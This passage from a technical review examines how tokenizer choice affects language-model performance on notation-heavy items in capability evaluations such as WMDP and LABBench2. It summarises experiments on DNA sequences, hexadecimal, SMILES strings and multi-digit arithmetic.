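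Results on LABBench2 are consistent with this. Laurent and colleagues found that models scored lowest on tasks that required finding or changing a specific part of a longer sequence, as in primer design, and did better at judging a whole sequence, for example how repetitive it is. They conclude that models are still weak at handling exact strings. But they did not compare tokenizers, and primer design involves more steps than judging repetitiveness, so token splits may explain only part of the gap or none of it.

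### Hexadecimal and long numbers

Hexadecimal writes each byte of data as two characters from 0 to 9 and a to f. The word "Hello" is `48 65 6c 6c 6f`, or `0x48656c6c6f` as programmers often write it. Here the rules determine Llama 2's tokens completely, apart from a marker at the start of the text:

| Tokenizer | Split |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | `0 x 4 8 6 5 6 c 6 c 6 f` |
| cl100k, o200k, Llama 3 | `0 x 486 56 c 6 c 6 f` |

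In the second row, `486` contains the first byte and half of the second. To decode the word, a model has to recover the digits inside the token and regroup them in pairs. All three tokenizers also separate digits from letters, so the 120 of 256 possible bytes that mix a digit and a letter, such as `6c`, can never be one token.

Spaces between the bytes would keep `48` and `65` apart. Whether a model working in a Linux shell gets those spaces depends on the command it uses. `hexdump -C` prints `48 65`, but `xxd` by default prints `4865`, which the tokenizer splits into `486` and `5`. The tokenizer can therefore split the same file differently in two attempts at the same challenge.

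Long numbers occur mainly in cryptography challenges. A 2,048-bit encryption key contains a number of up to 617 decimal digits. Llama 2 splits a 617-digit number into 617 tokens, while a tokenizer that groups digits in threes splits it into 206. Grouping digits from the left can cause a model to make mistakes when it compares numbers of different lengths. For example, 1000000 becomes `100 000 0` and 999999 becomes `999 999`, so the smaller number starts with the larger group. The comparison is simpler when both numbers have the same length, because their groups line up.

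Laboratory questions rarely contain numbers this long. A volume of 1500 microlitres becomes `150 0`, but this split should seldom cause an error because four-digit numbers are very common in training data.

### Notation as the skill or the wrapping

Some items are meant to test how well a model handles notation, as when it must design primers, find a fault in assembly code or decode a hidden command. If a tokenizer makes a model worse at these tasks, the model has lost some of the ability being tested, at least when it works without tools.

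Other items use notation only to present a knowledge question. An item might give a solvent as a SMILES string and ask how to store it safely. A model that knows the answer could still fail because it doesn't recognise the string. A practical way to sort items is to replace the notation with a name or description and check whether the item still tests the same thing. The solvent item would still test knowledge of safe storage, but a primer-design task would no longer test primer design if a description replaced the DNA sequence.

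Many items fall between the two. The sample biology question from WMDP that Li and colleagues print has four mutation codes as its options. Such a code gives the original building block, its position and its replacement, as in the invented `A123T`. The cl100k, o200k and Llama 3 tokenizers split this example into `A 123 T`, while Llama 2's splits it into `A 1 2 3 T`. The item mostly tests knowledge, because the model must tell the codes apart but doesn't have to calculate with the positions, and it answers with a letter.

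WMDP's code questions are harder to sort. Some require a model to trace a function line by line, while others might only require it to recognise a well-known tool from a few lines. Only part of the 49% may therefore test skill with notation, and the published categories don't separate the two kinds of question.

### Why many tests should be little affected

The biology tests consist largely of prose, which a switch should affect less than notation, although Claude's newer tokenizer splits English more finely too.

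Images don't pass through the text tokenizer. In the image questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, part of the information is in the picture, so a change in image resolution is a more plausible cause of a score change than a change in how the text is split into tokens.

Tools also reduce the dependence on tokens, because a Python program processes a sequence letter by letter, whatever tokenizer the model has. Meta runs SeqQA both with and without Python and standard biology libraries. Laurent and colleagues found that tools, probably code execution in particular, substantially raised scores on sequence tasks and narrowed the gaps between models.

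The model still has to get the sequence into the program. The program can read a sequence directly from a file, but if the sequence is in the question, the model must copy every letter into its code, and an error there will spoil the result. Two of the models that Laurent and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did better on DNA-assembly tasks when they had tools and the sequences were in files than when they had tools and the sequences were in the question. Laurent and colleagues suggest that this is because the sequences are long, often 3,000 letters or more. The evidence is weak because there were only 14 such tasks, but it is what we would expect if copying limited the models' performance.

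The tasks remain hard even with tools. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that breaks sequence questions into steps and runs them as code. The system raised four models' scores to between 66% and 75% on LABBench2's sequence tasks. Designing primers to join DNA fragments remained among the hardest tasks, and a manual check found that several design questions had more than one valid answer. Changing the tokenizer would not remove planning or grading errors like these.

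Something similar seems to hold for hacking tasks. Meta built 12 challenges that require taking over a program through a flaw in how it handles memory, and none of its four models solved more than two. Meta mainly attributes the failures to trouble with long sequences of steps, too little use of debugging tools and a failure to find new techniques. It doesn't mention misreading hexadecimal, although it didn't test for that separately. The model also has to copy the flag into its final answer, but flags are usually short, so the risk of a copying error is small.

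## How much do scores differ when only the tokenizer differs?

Developers don't release models that differ only in their tokenizer, but researchers have made some by training small models and adapting a mid-sized one. Their experiments cover chemistry, technical notation and arithmetic, but don't include tests of hazardous capability.

### Fourteen models with fourteen tokenizers

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models, each with a different existing tokenizer, including those of GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2. All 14 use the Llama 3.2 architecture and have about one billion parameters outside the embedding table. They trained on the same documents in the same order. By token count, 40% of the text was English, and the rest was split equally among Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. If two models had a token in common, they started training with the same vector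 for it.

The models still differed in total parameters, because a larger vocabulary needs a larger embedding table. They also differed in the amount of training text, because the number of tokens was fixed. The text came to 287 gigabytes with the tokenizer of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, and 452 gigabytes with Llama 3.2's. Both differences count as part of the split effect, since a real tokenizer switch can cause them too.

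The test uses easy multiple-choice questions, such as the chemical formula for water. More than 70% of the models answered each question correctly in its plain form. The team wrote altered versions that keep the meaning but change the tokens. Some contain typing errors, some give formulas in LaTeX, a code for typesetting mathematics, and some show a molecule drawn with keyboard characters. A model's answer is the option with the highest probability, adjusted for length in bytes. Adjusting for length in tokens would have made the scoring itself depend on the tokenizer.

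The main result for each model is its relative drop in accuracy:

*relative drop = (accuracy on plain questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on plain questions*

A model that answers 90% of the plain questions and 63% of the altered ones has a relative drop of 0.30. With a drop of 0.22, it would have answered 70% of the altered ones. At this level of accuracy, a difference of 0.08 between two tokenizers therefore means a difference of about seven percentage points on the altered questions.

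### Results on technical notation

The average drop was 0.22 for LaTeX and 0.28 for the category labelled STEM. Typing errors and similar noise in English caused a smaller drop, 0.15. The STEM drop ranged from 0.10 with TokenMonster, an experimental tokenizer that looks ahead before it decides where to cut, to 0.43 with Mistral's Tekken. (Altıntaş and colleagues list Tekken as giving every digit its own token, which contradicts the three-digit limit in the Docs.rs library.)

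The STEM category consists mainly of diagrams drawn with text characters, such as molecules, trees and flowcharts. It doesn't test SMILES or gene sequences. All 14 models recognised `CH4` as methane, but only the two models using the Llama 3.2 and GPT-2 tokenizers recognised a drawing of the same molecule.

One question about units shows how much formatting can matter. The models had to say what cubic metres measure, with the unit written in four ways:

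| Unit written as | Llama 3.2's split | Qwen 3's split | Correct models, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `m^3` | `m ^ 3` | the same | 14 |
| `$m^3$` | `$m ^ 3 $` | the same | 8 |
| `$m^{3}$` | `$m ^{ 3 }$` | the same | 2 |
| the last form with spaces inside the braces | `$m ^{ 3 }$`, spaces not shown | the same | 2 |

Only the models with the TokenMonster and Qwen 3 tokenizers still answered correctly at the end. Qwen 3 splits the unit exactly as Llama 3.2 does, but the Llama 3.2 model failed, so the split of the unit can't explain the difference between those two models' results. The models could have learned different things from their training text, the tokenizers could split another part of the question differently, or the difference could be due to chance.

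### Stand-ins for real switches

Some of the 14 tokenizers can serve as proxies for those in released models. Phi-3 uses Llama 2's tokenizer with 64 more entries, and GPT-3 used GPT-2's. Meta built Llama 3's vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens from GPT-4's tokenizer, cl100k, and another 28,000 mainly for languages other than English. Llama 3.2's tokenizer can therefore serve as a proxy for Llama 3's and, less exactly, GPT-4's. A larger drop means that the model handles the notation less well.

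| Real switch | Stand-ins | STEM drop | LaTeX drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to Llama 3 | Phi-3 to Llama 3.2 | 0.22 to 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.17 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-2 to Llama 3.2 | 0.35 to 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.17 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 to GPT-4o | 0.30 to 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.24 |

On these figures, Meta's switch would have made diagrams harder and LaTeX easier, while the switch to GPT-4o's tokenizer would have made both slightly harder. None of the changes exceeds 0.08.

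Differences of this size also appear when the tokenizer stays the same. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama 3.2 version three times, changing only the seed, the number that sets the random starting values. The STEM drops were 0.26, 0.29 and 0.37, and the LaTeX drops were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.19. Every change in the table is smaller than the gap between the best and worst of these three runs, so the table doesn't establish whether any of the switches helped or hurt.

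In a second check, Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models on exactly the same text, instead of the same number of tokens. The average drop over all categories hardly changed, which they take as a sign that the results are stable. But the results for STEM alone were not stable, since the drop rose from 0.29 to 0.48 with Qwen 3's tokenizer and from 0.36 to 0.51 with Gemma 2's. It changed by only 0.02 with the other two.

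Part of the problem is that the STEM set has only 44 plain questions. The team wrote hundreds of altered versions of them, but several versions of one question are much less informative than several different questions, because a model that doesn't know one of the 44 facts well can do poorly on every version of that question.

Ordinary variation between training runs could account for a good part of the full range, from 0.10 to 0.43. The STEM drops have a standard deviation of about 0.09 across the 14 tokenizers and 0.06 across the three seeds, though three runs give only a rough estimate. Altıntaş and colleagues report that most of the differences they discuss are statistically significant. Their tests account for variation from the choice of questions, but not fully for variation between training runs with the same tokenizer.

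The average over all categories varies less across the three seeds. It was between 0.24 and 0.27 for them, compared with 0.17 for TokenMonster. This is fairly good evidence that tokenizers affect how well a model handles altered text. The evidence on particular tokenizer switches and kinds of notation is much weaker.

### Adding chemical tokens to Llama 3

The effect was much larger when researchers designed a vocabulary for the notation they were testing. In *The Tokenization Bottleneck*, Kalamkar, Letcher and colleagues (2025) further trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 16 billion tokens, half from general web text and half from chemistry texts, mostly patents. They trained one version with the original vocabulary and another with 17,795 additional tokens, 16,795 of which were common pieces of SMILES strings.

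The new tokens shortened molecules considerably. The median SMILES string in their collection took 41 tokens with the original vocabulary and 10 with the extended one. Toluene, a common solvent, went from five tokens to one:

`Cc 1 cc ccc 1` became `Cc1ccccc1`

The team then tested both versions on chemistry tasks and counted exact matches with the correct answer:

| Task | Items | Original vocabulary | Extended vocabulary |
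|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the product of a reaction | 4,062 | 201 (5%) | 2,507 (62%) |
| Find the starting materials for a product | 4,156 | 22 (0.5%) | 1,366 (33%) |
| Convert a systematic name to SMILES | 2,993 | 139 (5%) | 1,695 (57%) |
| Convert SMILES to a systematic name | 2,993 | 7 (0.2%) | 171 (6%) |
| Convert a systematic name to a formula | 2,993 | 127 (4%) | 289 (10%) |
| Convert SMILES to a formula | 2,993 | 357 (12%) | 77 (3%) |

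The first two tasks are close to what a chemistry hazard test covers, since planning a synthesis involves predicting reactions and working backwards from a target molecule. The version with the original vocabulary wrote invalid SMILES strings for only 60 of its 4,062 predicted products, so nearly all of its errors were valid strings for the wrong molecule.

The last row is a clear exception to Kalamkar and colleagues' statement that the extended version consistently did better. To convert SMILES to a formula, a model has to count atoms, which large tokens can make harder. A model with the extended vocabulary needs to have learned that toluene's single token contains seven carbons. This would explain the result, but the team didn't test it.

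### Why the chemistry result is an extreme case

This tokenizer switch is unlike any general-purpose one. Kalamkar and colleagues chose their new tokens by analysing the SMILES strings in their training data, part of which came from the same collection as the test. They kept the test items out of training, but the vocabulary still suited the kinds of molecules in the test unusually well. When OpenAI or Meta enlarges a vocabulary, most of the new tokens go to ordinary words, other languages and code. Anthropic's switch instead increased the number of tokens in most of the texts that Willison counted.

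The size of the gap also depends on the version with the original vocabulary, which did surprisingly badly. After training on billions of tokens of chemistry, it was worse than the unmodified Llama 3 at some chemistry tasks. It converted 127 names to exactly the right formula, down from 166, and described molecules less accurately. Its typical error in predicting how readily a substance dissolves in fat rather than water rose from about 8 to 60. The extended version also did badly on this last task, with an error of 31. Something in the training set-up evidently didn't work well, and it may have hurt one version more than the other.

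Kalamkar and colleagues report one training run for each vocabulary. Each task has thousands of questions, so the choice of questions can't explain a difference between 5% and 62%. A second run might still give a different gap, especially if each version had its own learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model. The team added tokens that mark where a molecule begins and ends, but doesn't say whether the comparison version had them. If it didn't, the markers could have contributed to the difference.

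A repeat of the experiment would have to give very different results to eliminate the effect on reaction prediction. The experiment is good evidence that a vocabulary can matter a great deal for chemistry, but it does not show how much an ordinary switch between general-purpose tokenizers matters.

### Reading tokens and writing tokens

Switching tokenizers normally changes both a model's input tokens and its output tokens. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) separated the two by training very small models (about 3.4 million parameters) to add numbers of up to three digits.

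In the problem 347 + 231 = 578, a model can read each operand as one token, such as `347`, or as three, `3 4 7`. It can also write the answer as `578` or as `5 7 8`, which gives four combinations. The team trained models for each combination with ten seeds and 18 settings of the learning rate and one other training parameter. All the models had the same architecture, training problems and available vocabulary.

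Baeumel and colleagues argue that the output split matters most because it sets the task a model learns. Training corrects a language model according to how much probability it gave to the right next token. If the answer is the single token `578`, the model chooses among 1,000 tokens in one step, and 579 counts as simply wrong although two of its digits are right. If the answer is three tokens, the model makes three choices among ten digits, each corrected separately. Random guessing succeeds once in 1,000 attempts either way, but the model with digit tokens gets more specific feedback.

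In the main experiment, the models wrote all numbers backwards, so 578 became 875. This makes digit-by-digit addition simpler, because each carry goes to the next digit. The team compared the four combinations using the training settings that worked best for the two ordinary ones. Models that wrote single digits learned fast and reliably, while those that wrote whole numbers learned unreliably. How they read the operands made little difference.

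The accuracy of the best models is less clear-cut. The table shows the average over the five best saved models for each combination with reversed digits, and over the four best with digits in the usual order:

| Reads | Writes | Reversed digits | Usual order |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits | digits | 100% | 100% |
| whole numbers | digits | 98.6% | 100% |
| digits | whole numbers | 98.9% | 96% |
| whole numbers | whole numbers | 85.3% | 90% |

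With reversed digits, the third row is almost identical to the second, and only the models that both read and wrote whole numbers did badly. If only the output split mattered, the third row would resemble the fourth. So a model can learn to write whole numbers almost perfectly if it reads digits.

These averages include only the most successful models, so they don't contradict the finding that whole-number answers are harder to learn reliably. The results for the usual order also fit the argument better, since both combinations that wrote digits reached 100% and both that wrote whole numbers fell short. But of the two that wrote whole numbers, the one that read digits scored about six percentage points higher. The experiment supports the view that the output split strongly influences learning, but it doesn't show that the input split is unimportant.

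Baeumel and colleagues also tried to predict the answer's digits from the models' internal activity just before the models began to write. With reversed digits, models that wrote one digit at a time had computed only the first digit by then, while models that wrote whole numbers had computed all three. With digits in the usual order, the models that wrote one digit at a time had also partly computed the later digits, because the first digit can depend on a carry from them.

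A tokenizer switch could therefore affect a written answer more than a multiple-choice answer about the same sequence. When a model writes a primer for LABBench2, for example, the tokenizer determines how many bases the model must get right at each step.

Larger output tokens made addition harder to learn, but in the chemistry experiments the model with larger tokens was far better at predicting reactions. One possible reason is that most of a molecule survives a reaction unchanged, so the model can copy those parts, and larger tokens make copying easier. When adding numbers, the model has to compute every digit of the answer. If this is right, the same tokenizer switch could raise scores on one kind of notation-heavy item and lower them on another.

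### How far small models speak for frontier systems

Most of these models are far smaller than the systems that hazard tests are meant for. To check whether size matters, Altıntaş and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 versions with 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters. Accuracy on the plain questions rose with size, from 78 to 87 to 93%, but the share of correct answers lost to altered notation stayed similar, with no clear trend. The average loss was 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22, and the loss for STEM was 0.24, 0.29 and 0.26.

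More training seems to help more than size. The team also tested existing models from several developers, nearly all trained on far more text than the 14 small models. Their average drop was 0.12 for STEM and 0.09 for LaTeX, less than half that of the small models. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude from all their results that tokenizer design matters more for this kind of robustness than size, training length or data. That conclusion doesn't seem to hold for technical notation. With Qwen 3's tokenizer, the small models had STEM drops of 0.29 and 0.48, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters had drops between −0.01 and 0.06. Both groups use the same tokenizer, so the improvement must come from other parts of the training.

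More training does not always remove the problem. Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters still had a STEM drop of 0.23. The developers' models also differ in too many ways to tell which part of the training helped.

A frontier system also answers questions differently from all of these models. Altıntaş and colleagues tested base models on multiple-choice questions and left out code and harder mathematics because models of this size gave inconsistent results. A frontier system can reason at length before it answers, and may be able to use tools. It can write a long number as separate digits, or a molecule atom by atom, before working with it. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that intermediate steps like these, and training methods that reward a whole solution, could change the effect they found, and that they can't predict how large the effect would be in practice.

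The mechanisms probably carry over to frontier models, which still read and write tokens and are still corrected one token at a time in the first stage of training. We can't tell from the small models whether this lowers scores on a hazard test by a few points or has no measurable effect. A switch between general-purpose tokenizers seems unlikely to produce effects as large as those in the chemistry experiment, unless the developer has deliberately added tokens for the notation in the test.

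### Predicting the direction from the vocabulary

Common measures of a tokenizer, such as the average number of tokens per word, are poor guides to whether switching tokenizers will raise or lower a score. Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant correlation between these measures and performance on their test. They cite two studies from 2024 that also found that a tokenizer's efficiency at compressing text doesn't reliably predict how well a model performs.

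Vocabulary size doesn't explain much of the difference either. TokenMonster and Phi-3 both have vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, but their average drops were 0.17 and 0.25, almost the full range across the 14 models. TokenMonster had the smallest drop but also the lowest accuracy on the plain questions, 76% against an average of 84%.

The rule for splitting digits doesn't predict the STEM results any better. Among the tokenizers that give each digit its own token, the drop ranged from 0.22 to 0.43. The three that group digits in threes had drops of 0.29, 0.30 and 0.33, in the middle of that range. The category consists mainly of diagrams, so this comparison provides little evidence about arithmetic, but it shows that one visible feature of a tokenizer may be no use in predicting how a model handles technical text in general.

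On standard tests of language and reasoning, models with large vocabularies tended to do better. Altıntaş and colleagues name six, which use the tokenizers of Aya, XGLM, mBERT, Gemma 2, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. These six models also trained on the most text, between 446 and 477 gigabytes, because their tokens were longer on average. Their advantage may come from the additional text rather than from how the tokenizers split the questions.

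Existing tokenizers differ in many ways at once, including their algorithm, training text and treatment of spaces, so comparing 14 of them can't isolate the effect of any one feature. Evaluators have to test the models on particular items to learn whether a tokenizer switch has made those items easier or harder.

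## What happens when one model reads the same problem split differently?

Researchers can give one trained model the same problem split into tokens in two ways. Because the model's training is the same in both cases, any difference in its answers must come from how it reads the problem or writes the answer. A real tokenizer switch also changes what a model learns in training, and this kind of experiment doesn't measure that effect.

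### Adding numbers with and without commas

The clearest results come from OpenAI's models of 2023. Singh and Strouse asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to add two numbers of seven to nine digits, written with or without commas. Their tokenizer, cl100k, groups digits in threes from the left, and commas make it group them from the right instead. One of the problems was 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Leaving out the commas themselves, the two splits are:

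| | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without commas | `830 208 0` | `352 945 6` | `118 315 36` |
| With commas | `8 302 080` | `3 529 456` | `11 831 536` |

With commas, each group in the answer is the sum of the matching groups: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. Without commas, the first groups, 830 and 352, add up to 1182, and a carry from the next groups makes it 1183. The first token of the answer holds only three of these four digits, so the model has to write `118` and start the next token with the leftover 3, followed by two digits from the next pair of groups.

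Each prompt gave eight solved examples before the problem. Adding commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Each figure comes from only 90 problems, but gains of more than 14 points are too large to be due to chance.

Singh and Strouse then wrote 1,300 more problems to find out where GPT-3.5 went wrong. Without commas, it solved 94% of the problems whose answer was as long as the longer number. In 4302080 + 3529456 = 7831536, for example, the tokenizer splits the answer into `783 153 6`, which lines up with the groups in both numbers. But when a final carry made the answer longer than both numbers, as in the sum above, GPT-3.5 solved only 8.25%. It did well when one number was shorter than the other, even though the groups in those two numbers don't line up either, so the errors seem to come from the mismatch with the answer.

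In nearly all the wrong answers to these longer sums, the first three digits were right and the fourth, the leftover digit that has to start the second token, was wrong. GPT-3.5's token probabilities looked like a guess among ten digits, which would succeed about 10% of the time, close to the 8.25% it achieved. The number of carries, which makes a sum harder for people, had no visible effect.

GPT-3.5 was very good at most of these long addition sums and could hardly do the others. An evaluator who saw only the average of 75.6% might conclude instead that it was fairly good at long addition.

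### Checking other explanations

To test whether commas help because of how they split the number or because the format is common in ordinary text, Singh and Strouse replaced them with spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs. GPT-3.5 did about as well with hash signs as with commas, though few people write numbers like 8#302#080.

Commas also add tokens, and a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so the extra tokens might give it more computation for the sum. To test this, Singh and Strouse put commas in the wrong places, as in 830,208,0, which keeps the grouping from the left but gives the prompt as many tokens as correct commas do. They also added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change brought accuracy close to the level with correct commas. Misplaced commas often lowered accuracy, probably in part because the format is so unusual.

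In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) later changed the split without changing the text, by feeding tokens directly into the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Its tokenizer also groups digits in threes from the left. On 1,000 ten-digit addition and subtraction problems, grouping the digits from the right instead raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%. The effect therefore doesn't depend on commas and isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

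*Say Anything but This* (2026) takes results like these as a sign that models often follow the structure of their tokens instead of abstract rules they have learned. The errors in the fourth digit fit this view.

### How the effect changed between versions

Singh and Strouse repeated the test on later versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all with the same tokenizer. The June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 benefited from commas about as much as the March version. GPT-4 benefited much less in June than in March, because it had become better at sums without commas. The benefit grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, released in November, which was also slightly worse at addition overall. The larger set of problems showed the same increase from the June version to GPT-4 Turbo, so the increase wasn't specific to the original 90 problems.

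Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models are better at overcoming an awkward split, and that the effect returned because GPT-4 Turbo is presumably smaller than GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes. Size also probably doesn't explain the change between March and June, since both versions were updates of the same model. Singh and Strouse note that conclusions are hard to draw without knowing what OpenAI changed.

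A model's sensitivity to splits can therefore change between versions even if the tokenizer stays the same. An evaluator who measured the effect of commas on GPT-4 in March and used that measurement to correct a score from June would have corrected too much. Such changes also make it harder to use pairs of versions that share a tokenizer as controls, because the newer model may handle the splits it receives better or worse than the older one did.

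Researchers rarely report the information needed to track this over time. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only about 10% reported how the models split numbers, and 69% compared models that split them differently without mentioning the difference.

### Unfamiliar splits of ordinary text

Most test questions are prose, and models handle unusual splits of prose much better. A vocabulary usually allows several ways to split a word. The word "cat", with the space before it, could be one token or two, ` c` and `at`. The tokenizer always produces the same split, so a model's training data normally contains only that one.

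Zheng and colleagues gave three models text split in ways they had not been trained on. One method broke the usual tokens into smaller ones at random, and the other split the text into single characters. The models could still write their answers in their usual tokens. The team ran 20 benchmarks on knowledge, common sense, mathematics and reading, and calculated what share of its normal performance each model kept. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on one of these benchmarks, MMLU, which has four-option questions on academic subjects.

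| Model | Kept with random splits | Kept with single characters | MMLU, usual split | MMLU, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 93.4% | 90.8% | 71.7% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 87.7% | 79.4% | 68.2% | 44.2% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 73.1% | 62.0% | 59.5% | 30.4% |

The averages overstate the models' robustness because they include lucky guesses. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU. Llama 3.1 scored 43 points above that with its usual split and 19 points above it when the text was split into single characters, so it lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. WMDP also uses four-option questions, so the same caution applies.

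A tokenizer switch should hurt a model's performance on prose less than the unfamiliar splits in these experiments did, because the developer trains the new model on the new splits. If Qwen 2.5 loses only about 7% of its performance on finer splits it wasn't trained on, a much stronger model that was trained on its finer splits, such as Claude Opus 4.7, probably loses very little.

Robustness also depends on post-training. Zheng and colleagues found that base models wrote misspelled nonsense when given text as single characters, while versions trained to follow instructions answered normally. The base version of Llama 3.1 could still recognise the words, repeating 91% of them correctly, against 92% for the instruction-tuned version. But neither version could reliably distinguish an unusual split from a real spelling mistake. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the base model imitates the apparent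 mistakes, while the tuned model has learned to answer fluently however badly the question is written.

If this is right, a developer could change how sensitive a model is to splits by changing only its post-training. This might have happened to GPT-4 between March and June 2023, though there is no direct evidence.

### How models put words back together

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism inside three models. They gave the models text split into single characters. After each layer (one of the successive steps in which a model processes its input), they compared the model's internal activity with the vectors for whole tokens. They counted a token from the usual split as recovered if it was among the five closest matches at any position in the text.

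At its best layer, Gemma 2 9B recovered about 96% of the usual tokens. Llama 3.2 3B recovered 56 to 71%, depending on the benchmark, and Qwen 2.5 7B recovered 51 to 55%.

The models also use these recovered words. When Yang and colleagues removed the part of the model's activity that corresponded to a recovered token, starting from an early layer, accuracy fell substantially. Removing it only in late layers had little effect, presumably because the model had already used the word by then. Accuracy also fell when they stopped the letters of a word from exchanging information in the early layers.

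The recovery score doesn't predict robustness well across developers. Qwen 2.5 recovered fewer tokens than Llama 3.2, but on a set of easy science questions it lost 2.3 points when the text was split into single characters, while Llama 3.2 lost 35.8. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain such differences. Within one developer's models, larger ones are much more robust. On the same questions, Qwen 2.5 lost 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 with three billion and 2.3 with seven billion.

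The largest models may therefore lose almost nothing on plain-language items. Outsiders can't easily check this for closed models. When Singh and Strouse ran their tests, for example, OpenAI's interface accepted only text, so they couldn't choose the tokens themselves and had to control the split with commas.

### Robustness in other languages

English is an easy case. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) ran similar tests in 27 languages. When the text was split at random, the average score fell by 24% for Llama 3.1, 11% for Qwen 3 and 10% for Gemma 3. When it was split into single characters, the average score fell by 41%, 16% and 21% respectively.

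Random splits tended to hurt performance more in languages whose words take more tokens in the usual split. Within English, science questions with more tokens per word were also more likely to go wrong under a random split. A SMILES string or a gene sequence has no spaces, so it resembles one very long word made of many tokens. This suggests that such notation could be more fragile than prose, although Ghosh and Jyothi didn't test SMILES strings or gene sequences.

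Random splits also make the text longer, which might lower accuracy by itself. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi tested unusual splits with almost the same number of tokens as the usual one. They conclude that most of the performance gap remains, but their figures for Qwen 3 support a weaker claim. With splits up to 5% longer than usual, accuracy on science questions fell by an average of 2.8 points across 24 languages, compared with 6.5 points for ordinary random splits. In English it fell by 0.1 points. A split of nearly normal length also tends to change fewer boundaries, so the check can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of changed boundaries.

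Further training did not make Qwen 3 much less sensitive to how text is split. Ghosh and Jyothi trained it on up to 30 copies of each English example, split in many different ways. Accuracy rose for every kind of split, including the usual one. But even with the most successful training method, random splits still lowered accuracy by 8.6% in relative terms, compared with 8.5% before training.

### Recognising words and handling characters

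An unusual split that makes prose harder for a model can make other tasks easier. Zheng and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on four tasks, chosen because they seemed to depend on characters or digits. They split the text into single characters for three of the tasks and grouped digits from the right for the fourth.

| Task | Usual split | Unusual split |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often a letter occurs | 66.5% | 73.5% |
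| Find words that form a given acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choose the right description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The same model lost 24 points on MMLU when its input was split into single characters. Word recovery is a plausible explanation for the contrast. To answer a question in prose, a model mainly has to identify the words, and it can usually reconstruct them from smaller pieces. Addition requires the value of each digit, which is harder to work out when the digits are grouped awkwardly. Word recovery should help less with a random gene sequence or encryption key, which contains no familiar words.

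The result for code is harder to explain, because the task is to work out what the code does, not how it is spelled. Zheng and colleagues suggest that single characters give the model more direct access to spelling, but they didn't test this. The result shows that a model can understand more code than its score with the usual split indicates, which matters for WMDP because its cyber part includes many questions about source code. However, a model trained from the start on finer splits might not gain the same 14 points.

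The split also matters more for some character-level tasks than for others. In *CharBench* (2025), a large test of questions about the letters in words, the split was only weakly related to how well models counted letters. Word length and the number of letters to count mattered more. But models did worse at questions about a letter's position when the letter was inside a long token. A tokenizer switch might therefore affect finding an enzyme's cutting site in a DNA sequence more than counting nitrogen atoms in a molecule.

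The average across benchmarks can be high even when the effects on a few items are large. If long sums made up 5% of a test, Llama 3.1's 34-point gain on them would raise the total score by only 1.7 points, even if those sums were the part of the test most relevant to the hazard.

### Models that can rewrite the problem

A model that can write before it answers can also change how the problem is split. In another experiment by Singh and Strouse, GPT-3.5 received long addition problems without commas, rewrote them with commas and then answered. It did nearly as well as when the problems came with commas, so rewriting removed almost the whole effect, even in a model from 2023. But it rewrote the problems only because the solved examples showed it how.

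GPT-3.5 improved less when it read the problem without commas and answered with them straight away than when it repeated the problem first. So how a finished model reads a number also matters. This is consistent with Baeumel and colleagues' finding that the output split matters most, because they studied what small models learn in training rather than how a finished model handles an unfamiliar format.

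Reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before answering, now often rewrite problems without being given examples. *SubTokenTest* (2026) covers practical tasks that depend on the characters inside tokens. In a task based on the board game Gomoku, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 wrote out each token character by character. R1 consistently did better than DeepSeek V3, which answers without such reasoning. The two share a tokenizer, so a tokenizer switch can't explain the improvement. GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4, but those models differ in their tokenizers and much else.

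Recent reasoning models can be very accurate on simple tasks of this kind. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), for example, gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, made almost no errors when counting characters in random strings.

*SubTokenTest* found that, to reach this accuracy, reasoning models often used tens or even hundreds of times as many tokens as models without reasoning. When the team reduced the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from high to low, its accuracy dropped sharply. They take this as a sign that the old difficulty with characters returns when a model has too few tokens to spell things out. That is plausible, since the model and its tokenizer were the same in both settings. But some of the tasks also require planning, which less reasoning would hurt too, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure sensitivity to splits. Among models with seven to 32 billion parameters, those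 with reasoning didn't always do better.

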